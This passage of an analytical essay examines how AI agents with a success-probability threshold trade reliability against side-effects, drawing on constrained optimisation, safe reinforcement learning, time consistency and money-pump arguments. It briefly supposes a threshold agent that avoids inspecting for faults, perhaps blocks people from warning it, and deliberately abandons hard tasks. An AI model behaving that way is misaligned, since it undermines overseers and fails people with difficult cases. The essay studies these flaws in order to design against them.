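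One experiment compares the two approaches on a two-class classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class has to be at least 70%. It first tries 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, so none landed at 70%. The same 20 numbers then served as step sizes for a multiplier that adjusts during training. Fifteen of them reached 70%, with an accuracy of 84%, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. The comparison slightly favors the constrained method because, as the paper acknowledges, a finer search might find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. It does show that the range of suitable penalty weights is much narrower than the range of suitable step sizes.

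In a second example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding an acceptable penalty weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. The adjustable multiplier made each run about 5% slower in the classification task and under 2% slower in this example.

Their argument about accountability seems to me the most relevant to AI agents. People can check whether a stated success level is met, and relaxing it visibly changes the specification. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. An owner can check whether an agent succeeds 95% of the time, but it's hard to see how anyone could audit an exchange rate of 285.7.

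Ramirez and colleagues consider a penalty more natural than a constraint for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold. By that test, "95% or so" for painting a car pink looks more like a preference than a requirement, which weakens the case for enforcing it regardless of the impact.

The advantage of constraints is less clear in robot-control experiments. In these tasks the constraint is on harm, so the agent maximizes reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit, and the multiplier is the weight on cost. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight simulated tasks. The best weight depended heavily on the task, and the reward gained per unit of extra cost varied even within one task.

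They then compared the best fixed weight for each limit with two rules that adjust the weight during training. The first rule raises the weight in proportion to the overshoot, and the second also reacts to the size of the current violation. Across four navigation tasks with two cost limits each, the average cost exceeded the limit in four of eight cases with the fixed weight, three with the first rule and four with the second. No method was consistently best. So adjusting the weight during training isn't reliably better than using a well-chosen fixed weight when the task stays the same, and its main advantage is that it avoids the search for that fixed weight.

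The more relevant test changes the task after training. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) trained a policy once, froze it, and ran it in unfamiliar versions of five environments. After each episode, they raised a multiplier on predicted cost if the episode had exceeded its budget and lowered it if the episode had stayed below. They compared this adaptive multiplier with the fixed one that had kept violations lowest on the training tasks without clearly reducing the return. The adaptive multiplier led to a lower average cost in four environments. In the fifth, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, it led to a higher cost and a higher return.

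In Ant, the adaptive multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% without a multiplier to 18.4%, but the average excess rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the remaining violations were larger. The multiplier also starts at zero and reacts only after an episode has gone over budget, so it can't help an agent with a single task.

These results carry over to an agent with a success threshold only with a change of sign. A rising multiplier makes the agent more cautious when the constraint limits harm, but makes it try harder when the constraint requires success. If conditions get worse, the multiplier keeps rising, so an adaptive multiplier leads the agent to accept however much impact is needed to reach p.

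### A threshold with a maximum price

One remedy is to let the multiplier adjust, but only up to a limit. Kwon and colleagues tested several multipliers on the training tasks and set the limit to the largest value up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its level without a multiplier. Their limit keeps a cautious agent useful. With a threshold on success, such a limit would keep a diligent agent from doing too much damage.

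As shown in the section on small weights, capping λ at some Λ is equivalent to penalizing the agent by Λ for each unit by which it falls short of p. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) proves a similar equivalence for models that must meet a requirement on every data point, with one multiplier per point. The multipliers become very large at points that are rare but strongly affect the result. Capping them, which in practice only requires clipping, is equivalent to allowing violations at those points with a penalty proportional to the size of the violation.

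With a maximum price of 1,000, the agent with the threshold behaves as follows.

| Factor on every impact | Success probability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 24.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.243 |

The agent never goes beyond the 0.95 threshold when impacts fall, and when they rise it gives up reliability instead of accepting unlimited impact. Doing nothing carries a penalty of 950, so the agent's expected impact can't exceed that. The designer has to choose the maximum exchange rate, but this needs much less precision than choosing a fixed rate. Any maximum above 285.7 gives the same behaviour on the original plans, and a maximum of 1,000 means that one percentage point of success is worth at most 10 units of impact.

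A multiplier with such a limit jumps between 0 and the limit when a policy crosses the threshold (as described in the section on small weights). *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a quadratic term that makes this change continuous.

A designer could limit total impact instead of the exchange rate. A limit of 200 on expected impact allows the mixture that follows the drastic plan one time in six, since its average impact is 175. A maximum exchange rate of 1,000 rules that mixture out, because the drastic plan adds 16,500 units of impact per unit of success, but it allows the impact of 400 in the top row. Using both limits seems sensible where the designer can justify both numbers, though the impact limit then needs a fallback for cases where no plan within it reaches p.

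### Choosing the reliability level at a price

Operations researchers had a model that covers all of these agents by the early 1980s. In the version that Wets (1982), in *Stochastic Programming*, presents, the decision-maker chooses the reliability level α along with the plan and pays a charge ρ(α) that never rises as α increases. In the terms used here, the agent minimizes

c + ρ(α), subject to s ≥ α.

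| Agent | Charge ρ(α) |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0 if α is at least p, infinite otherwise |
| Fixed rate | λ(1 − α) |
| Threshold with a maximum price | Λ · max(0, p − α) |

Wets describes the fixed threshold as the case where the modeller must attain a given level "at all cost". The other charges suit a modeller who has some idea of what weaker reliability is worth. He notes that such charges were uncommon in the models of the time, although the strict threshold is hard to defend in most applications if "at all cost" is taken literally.

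Machine learning has since developed similar models, called resilient constraints. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) relaxes a constraint until the marginal gain in the objective equals the marginal penalty for relaxing further. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) adds a penalty of β times the square of the relaxation, and recovers the strict constraint as β goes to infinity. This is the same squared penalty that left the agent 0.014 short of the threshold at a weight of 10,000. If impacts rise tenfold, the agent's success probability falls to 0.90 at the same weight.

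The shape of the charge above p matters as much as the shape below it. If the agent must follow a single plan, a small credit of 10 per unit of reliability above 0.95 makes it prefer plan F to E, because F's credit of 0.49 exceeds its extra impact of 0.1. D's extra impact of 174 over E is still far larger than its credit. But the credit is again a fixed exchange rate, so without F, the agent would switch to D once impacts had fallen to about a six-hundredth of their original values.

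## Planning over time and the value of information

So far the agent has made one decision, at the start. In most tasks, the agent acts in stages and learns along the way. Requiring a success probability of "at least 0.95" then means different things depending on whether the agent applies the requirement once, at the start, or again at each decision.

### A change of mind

Suppose that with probability 0.6 plan D runs whatever the agent does, because someone else controls that part of the job. Otherwise the agent has to choose between B and C. Planning in advance, it compares the same mixtures as in the section on utilities. Intending B gives an overall success probability of 0.9594 and an expected impact of 124, while intending C gives 0.9874 and 132. Both reach 0.95, so the agent intends to follow B, which has the lower expected impact. If D then doesn't run and the agent applies the threshold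 to the remaining plans, B's 0.90 falls short and it switches to C, even though its goal hasn't changed and it always knew that D might not run. This is the same independence reversal as before, except that the two choices are now made at different times.

An agent with a fixed exchange rate never does this, because its preferences satisfy independence.

A decision problem is time consistent if the plan that is best at the start is still best when the agent solves the problem again later. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) show in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* that ordinary planning problems have this property and that adding a chance constraint on the final state removes it. The agent can no longer find the best action for each situation separately, because how well it must do in one situation depends on how well it does in all the others. They call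 keeping the same threshold for every later problem a naive modelling choice.

Moshe Haviv had found the same difficulty in long-running tasks. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy for a constrained problem can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal policy is itself optimal from any situation the policy leads to. Chong, Miller and Adaska describe his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The agent must keep its expected share of time in "bad" states to at most 12.5%. With probability 0.5 it lands in a region where, whatever it does, it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it chooses between action a, which earns 10 per step, and action b, which earns 20 per step and puts it in bad states 10% of the time.

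At the start, b has an expected share of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent must plan to take a. But an agent that started at the choice would take b, since 10% is within the limit and b earns twice as much. Haviv's agent has to be careful because of bad luck it avoided, while the agent with the six plans may be less careful because of good luck it didn't have.

### Carrying the remaining requirement

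The repair is to give the agent a new threshold at the choice, equal to whatever it still has to contribute. D contributes 0.6 × 0.999 = 0.5994 to the overall success probability, so the requirement that remains for the other 40% of cases is

(0.95 − 0.5994)/0.4 = 0.8765.

B's success probability of 0.90 exceeds this, so the agent stays with B. If the road is blocked, the parcel agent from the section on writing the constraint needs a success probability of (0.95 − 0.9)/0.1 = 0.5, which is exactly what it can achieve in that case.

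Chong and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy that satisfies their optimality conditions from the start is also optimal at every state it can reach, provided the constraint at that state is the residual one. In Haviv's example the residual limit is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.20)/0.5 = 5%, so action b is no longer allowed and the agent has no reason to change its plan. Chong and colleagues also show that the same multiplier applies at all of these states. In the example with D the multiplier is 0, because B exceeds the threshold from the start and no other option has less impact. An agent that re-imposes the 0.95 threshold when it reaches the choice in effect raises the multiplier from 0 to 285.7.

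For tasks with many steps, Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a procedure that works backwards from the end. They limit a risk from above, but the method is the same for a success probability with the inequality reversed:

1. The state consists of the agent's situation and its current requirement.
2. At each step the agent chooses an action and also a requirement for every situation that might come next.
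3. The probability-weighted average of these new requirements has to be at least the current one.
4. Among the choices that satisfy this, the agent takes the one with the least expected impact.

The remaining requirement can be set in more than one way. The figure of 0.8765 gives all the spare reliability to the choice between B and C, whereas Chow and Pavone's formula keeps the same margin in every case. The plan exceeds 0.95 by 0.0094, so their formula sets the requirement at 0.90 − 0.0094 = 0.8906 if the choice comes up and 0.9896 if D runs. Weighted by their probabilities, the two requirements average to 0.95. B is acceptable under either rule.

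Carpentier and colleagues restore consistency in another way, by letting the agent's decisions depend on the whole probability distribution over situations as well as on its current situation. This takes far more computation than tracking one extra number, and they concede that nobody could solve the resulting equation in practice, because the distribution is infinite-dimensional.

### What the agent has to remember

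Many current methods add a number of this kind to the state, usually a budget that the agent uses up. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a driver crossing the country on toll roads, whose company reimburses him up to a fixed sum. Below that sum he has no reason to save, much as an agent gets no credit beyond p. The state holds his location and the money left. At the end, his reward is the pleasure of the trip, or a penalty if he has overspent.

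*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) tracks a budget by subtracting what the agent accumulates at each step, and shows that the agent then needs no other memory of its past. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the budget part of the system's dynamics and, when later costs are discounted, divides the remaining budget by the discount factor at each step. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026) adds the initial and remaining budgets to the text that the agent reads after each turn. According to the literature survey in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Xu and Mannor tracked accumulated reward in chance-constrained problems in 2011.

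A required success probability is harder to track than a budget. The driver can work out his remaining money from his receipts, but the agent choosing between B and C can't work out 0.8765 from past events, because the number depends on a run of D that did not take place. The agent has to remember that D would have run with probability 0.6 and succeeded with probability 0.999. If D had run with probability only 0.2, the remaining requirement would be (0.95 − 0.1998)/0.8 = 0.938, and B would not be good enough. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) describes a technique called value-demand augmentation that is closer to what a success threshold needs, since it records how much value the policy still has to deliver.

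This makes the agent harder to check. Without a record of the earlier odds, an owner who sees it choose a plan with a 10% chance of failure can't tell whether it is meeting the 95% requirement. An agent that overestimates how well things would have gone will also accept too much risk now. The average has no natural starting point either, so an agent that counts last month's very reliable jobs towards it could justify failing at today's. The designer therefore has to specify when the accounting begins, and it seems wise to have the agent write the requirement down before each chance event instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

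Tracking the requirement also takes more computing. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* notes that the amount of computing depends on the size of the enlarged state space. If the requirement is tracked in steps of 0.001, a task with 1,000 situations has about a million states.

### Requirements that become too lax or too strict

A consistent agent can still make foolish choices. Chong and colleagues give the example of someone who wants the probability of going broke before retirement to be at most 0.3 and who has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. If she loses, saving keeps her risk at 0.2. Winning is so unlikely that her overall risk would stay within the limit even if she were certain to go broke afterwards, so the optimal policy is to squander the winnings.

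Chow and Pavone claim that their procedure fixes this. In their version she wins with probability 0.1, and her risk of bankruptcy after a win is 1 if she squanders the money and 0.05 if she saves it. They report that the best consistent policy is to save in both cases, with an expected enjoyment of 12. This appears to be a mistake, because squandering after a win and saving after a loss has a risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the limit, and a higher expected enjoyment of 14. Their procedure makes her behavior consistent, but she still squanders the money if she wins.

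The same thing happens with the six plans. Suppose someone else runs plan C in 98% of cases and the outcome depends on the agent in the rest. The 98% already contribute 0.9506 to the overall probability of success, so the remaining requirement is below zero and the agent does nothing in the other 2%.

The opposite case is more worrying for safety. Suppose that with probability 0.6 someone else runs a plan that succeeds 92% of the time, and otherwise the agent chooses freely among the six plans. To reach 0.95 overall, the agent's own choice must succeed with probability (0.95 − 0.552)/0.4 = 0.995. The best mixture makes up for the weakness of the plan that didn't run by following the drastic plan, D, 86% of the time and C otherwise. Its expected impact is 177, compared with 24.29 for an agent that applied the 0.95 threshold to its own choice alone.

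Haviv proposes a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run share of time in bad states to stay within the limit in every run rather than on average. The agent then can't offset more time in bad states in one run with less in another. The constraint works poorly for a task that happens once, because a single run either succeeds or fails, so requiring success in every run means requiring certainty. Chong and colleagues also point out that no policy would satisfy the constraint in Haviv's own example, because the agent exceeds the limit in the unlucky region whatever it does.

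They recommend applying constraints only to what the agent's decisions control. In the example with D, this means requiring a success probability of 0.95 from the choice between B and C and leaving D out. An agent that interprets its goal this way from the start plans to follow C and does so, but its expected impact is 132 instead of 124.

An agent can therefore apply the 95% threshold consistently in two ways. It can require a 95% chance of success overall and carry any unused failure allowance into later decisions, or it can require a 95% chance at every decision point. An agent that plans by the first rule but acts by the second is inconsistent and should be avoided.

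### Paying not to know

Requiring a 95% chance of success at every choice also has a drawback, which operations researchers discovered in the 1970s. Suppose a task is easy with probability 0.95 and hard otherwise. A light plan has an impact of 1 and works only if the task is easy. A heavy plan has an impact of 100 and always works. The agent must choose a single plan, and it can first check, without penalty, whether the task is easy or hard.

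| Agent | If easy | If hard | Success probability | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | light | light | 0.95 | 1 |
| Looks, must reach 0.95 in each case | light | heavy | 1 | 5.95 |
| Looks, must reach 0.95 overall | light | nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The agent in the second row would accept up to 4.95 units of extra impact to avoid learning whether the task is easy or hard. Partial information can also have negative value. Suppose a test detects half of the hard tasks and never raises a false alarm. After an alarm, which happens 2.5% of the time, the agent must use the heavy plan. Without an alarm, the task is easy with probability 0.974, so the light plan is enough. The expected impact is 0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 100 = 3.475, so the test is worth 1 − 3.475 = −2.475.

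R. A. Blau published an example with this pattern in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), where the expected value of sample information was negative and the expected value of perfect information was lower still. Neither can happen to someone who maximizes expected utility, because they can always ignore free information, whereas an agent that must reach a 0.95 probability of success given everything it knows has to take what it has learned into account.

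A tiny difference in probability can determine whether the value of information is positive or negative. If the task is easy with probability 0.94 instead of 0.95, the uninformed agent can no longer rely on the light plan and always uses the heavy one. Looking first would reduce its expected impact from 100 to 6.94, so it would accept up to 93 units of impact to learn whether the task is easy.

If the threshold applies once, in advance, free information can't raise the minimum impact, because the informed agent can still use any policy open to the uninformed one, with the same overall success probability. In the example, the test lowers the minimum impact by 0.025 and perfect information lowers it by 0.05. However, the agent gains by abandoning every hard task. This is the deliberate failure described in the section on mixtures, and here it falls on the people with difficult cases.

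A designer might try to prevent this by requiring some minimum success probability on hard tasks. If the agent may randomize and the minimum is f, the lowest expected impact it can achieve after looking is 0.95 + 4.95f. This is more than the uninformed agent's impact of 1 when f exceeds about 1%. So in this example, as long as success beyond 95% earns nothing, the designer can't have an agent that both welcomes information and seriously attempts the hard tasks.

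Giving credit for that extra success removes the conflict. An agent with a fixed rate of λ = 1,000 uses the light plan if it doesn't look, and scores 950 − 1 = 949. If it looks, it uses the heavy plan on hard tasks and scores 1,000 − 5.95 = 994.05. It behaves exactly like the agent in the second row and has the same impact, but looking is worth about 45 to it because it counts the extra five percentage points of success.

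### The dispute over Blau's example

Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, answered Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They write that Blau believes his results lead to a dilemma. They also complain that he raises broad philosophical objections about Bayesian and classical statistics but only hints at how these bear on chance constraints.

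Hogan, Morris and Thompson made the criticism more general in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compare chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of corrective action after the uncertainty is resolved. The two kinds of model can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent, and they argue that much of the practical usefulness is lost in moving from one to the other. They find little evidence that users of chance constraints take the necessary care, and conclude that the technique is seriously deficient for modelling and of limited value for computing.

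Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, reply that the critics based a general criticism on one very simple, artificial example, which they analysed wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, answer that this is a side issue and does not affect their conclusions.

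R. Jagannathan tried a different defence in 1985. He attached a utility function to a chance-constrained problem and showed that the value of information is never negative in the resulting utility-maximization problem. LaValle (1987) objects that the new problem is not equivalent to the original, so the result doesn't refute examples such as Blau's. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), reviews the exchange and uses one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information in chance-constrained terms.

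LaValle seems to be right on the narrow point. The utility of the agent with λ = 1,000 removes the anomaly by giving credit for success above 95%, which the original goal rules out. Any utility would have to make this kind of change to the goal, because the capped goal violates independence. But the verdict of Hogan and colleagues goes too far for the goal discussed here. Blau's dilemma arises when the constraint applies again after each new piece of information. A designer who fixes the constraint once, in advance, avoids the dilemma but has to accept that the agent abandons hard tasks.

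An aversion to information would be a serious defect in an AI agent. A broom that re-imposes the 95% success threshold after every observation has a reason not to inspect the cauldron for leaks, and perhaps not to let anyone tell it about them.

### Can anyone exploit the agent?

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends the axioms of expected utility by showing how agents that violate them can lose out. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole series in advance. For an agent with the threshold goal, the natural measure of loss is impact instead of money.

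His pump for independence fits the example with D almost exactly. The agent starts with D at probability 0.6 and B otherwise.

1. At the start, someone offers to lock this arrangement in at a cost of 5 units of impact, which the agent incurs whether or not D runs.
2. If the agent declines and D doesn't run, it gets an offer to swap B for C.
3. An agent that re-imposes 0.95 foresees that it will accept the swap, since B alone falls short. For this agent, declining the lock means an expected impact of 132.
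4. With the lock, the expected impact is 124 + 5 = 129, so the agent accepts it.

The agent ends up with its original arrangement and 5 more units of impact, whatever happens with D. It could have avoided this extra impact by declining both offers. The same would happen with any added impact below 8. If C had an impact of 1,030, the agent would still switch to it, because a plan that reaches the threshold beats any plan that misses it. It would then accept a lock that added up to 408 units of impact. An agent that accepts this much impact to restrict its own later choices seems worrying even if no one exploits it.

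An agent that re-imposes the 0.95 threshold but doesn't foresee doing so declines the lock, because it intends to follow B. It then switches to C and ends up with a higher impact but also a higher success probability, so this isn't a money pump in the strict sense. Another of Gustafsson's pumps does exploit this agent. Adapted to the six plans, that pump starts with a coin toss. After heads, the agent holds C with probability 0.4 and otherwise D. After tails, it holds B with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. Someone then offers to swap B for C or C for B, which adds 1 unit of impact.

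- After heads both versions reach 0.95, so the agent takes B to reduce its impact from 132 to 125.
- After tails both versions miss 0.95, so the agent takes C to raise its success probability from 0.36 to 0.388.

The offers leave the overall probabilities unchanged at 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C, 0.3 for D and 0.3 for doing nothing, but the agent has incurred an extra unit of impact. Foresight doesn't help, because the exploiter can offer at the start to cancel the later trades for half a unit of impact.

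Both pumps fail against an agent that commits to 95% success overall and carries the remaining requirement forward. In the first, the agent's requirement after D fails to run is 0.8765, so it has no reason to make the swap, and therefore no use for the lock. In the second, no combination of choices reaches 0.95 overall, so the agent maximizes success over the whole game. It keeps C after heads and buys C after tails, which raises its overall success probability from 0.674 to 0.688, so the payment is not wasted.

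Gustafsson would not accept this defence. His arguments assume decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from its present choice. An agent that carries 0.8765 violates this principle, because the number comes from a branch the agent can no longer reach. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects six ways of sticking to a plan. He argues that acting against one's own present preference is irrational, that changing one's preferences to fit the plan amounts to conceding that the original ones were faulty, and that caring about the plan for its own sake is like caring about sunk costs.

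The agent with the remaining requirement prefers B at its threshold of 0.8765, so it doesn't act against its preference. The sunk-cost objection does apply to it, and the strength of that objection depends on the owner. The objection is weak for the fleet from the section on utilities, because D actually runs for 60% of the agents and the others can count on that reliability. An owner with a single job gets nothing from the success D would have had, so requiring 0.95 at the moment of choice seems more sensible for that owner.

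The objection about changing preferences also matters less to a designer than to a philosopher like Gustafsson, who wants to know whether the preferences are rational. A designer mainly wants an agent that doesn't waste impact, and can build in the carried requirement before the agent receives any offers.

Sticking to a plan does not protect the agent against his argument for continuity, which he regards as almost a money pump. Suppose the agent holds plan E with a one-in-a-billion chance that it never starts. Its success probability is now just below the 0.95 threshold, and someone offers to remove the flaw in exchange for 1,000 units of impact. Under the constrained goal, the agent accepts, and would do so however large the impact and however small the chance. Because this takes only one decision, it makes no difference whether the agent re-imposes the threshold later.

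The maximum price from the section on changing costs does help here. At 1,000 per unit of shortfall, the agent will accept only about a millionth of a unit of impact to repair plan E. The price also limits, but does not prevent, the losses from the first pump. On its own, B now counts as 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60, so the agent swaps it for C only if C's impact is below 60, and it never accepts a lock that adds more than 0.4 × (60 − 10) = 20.
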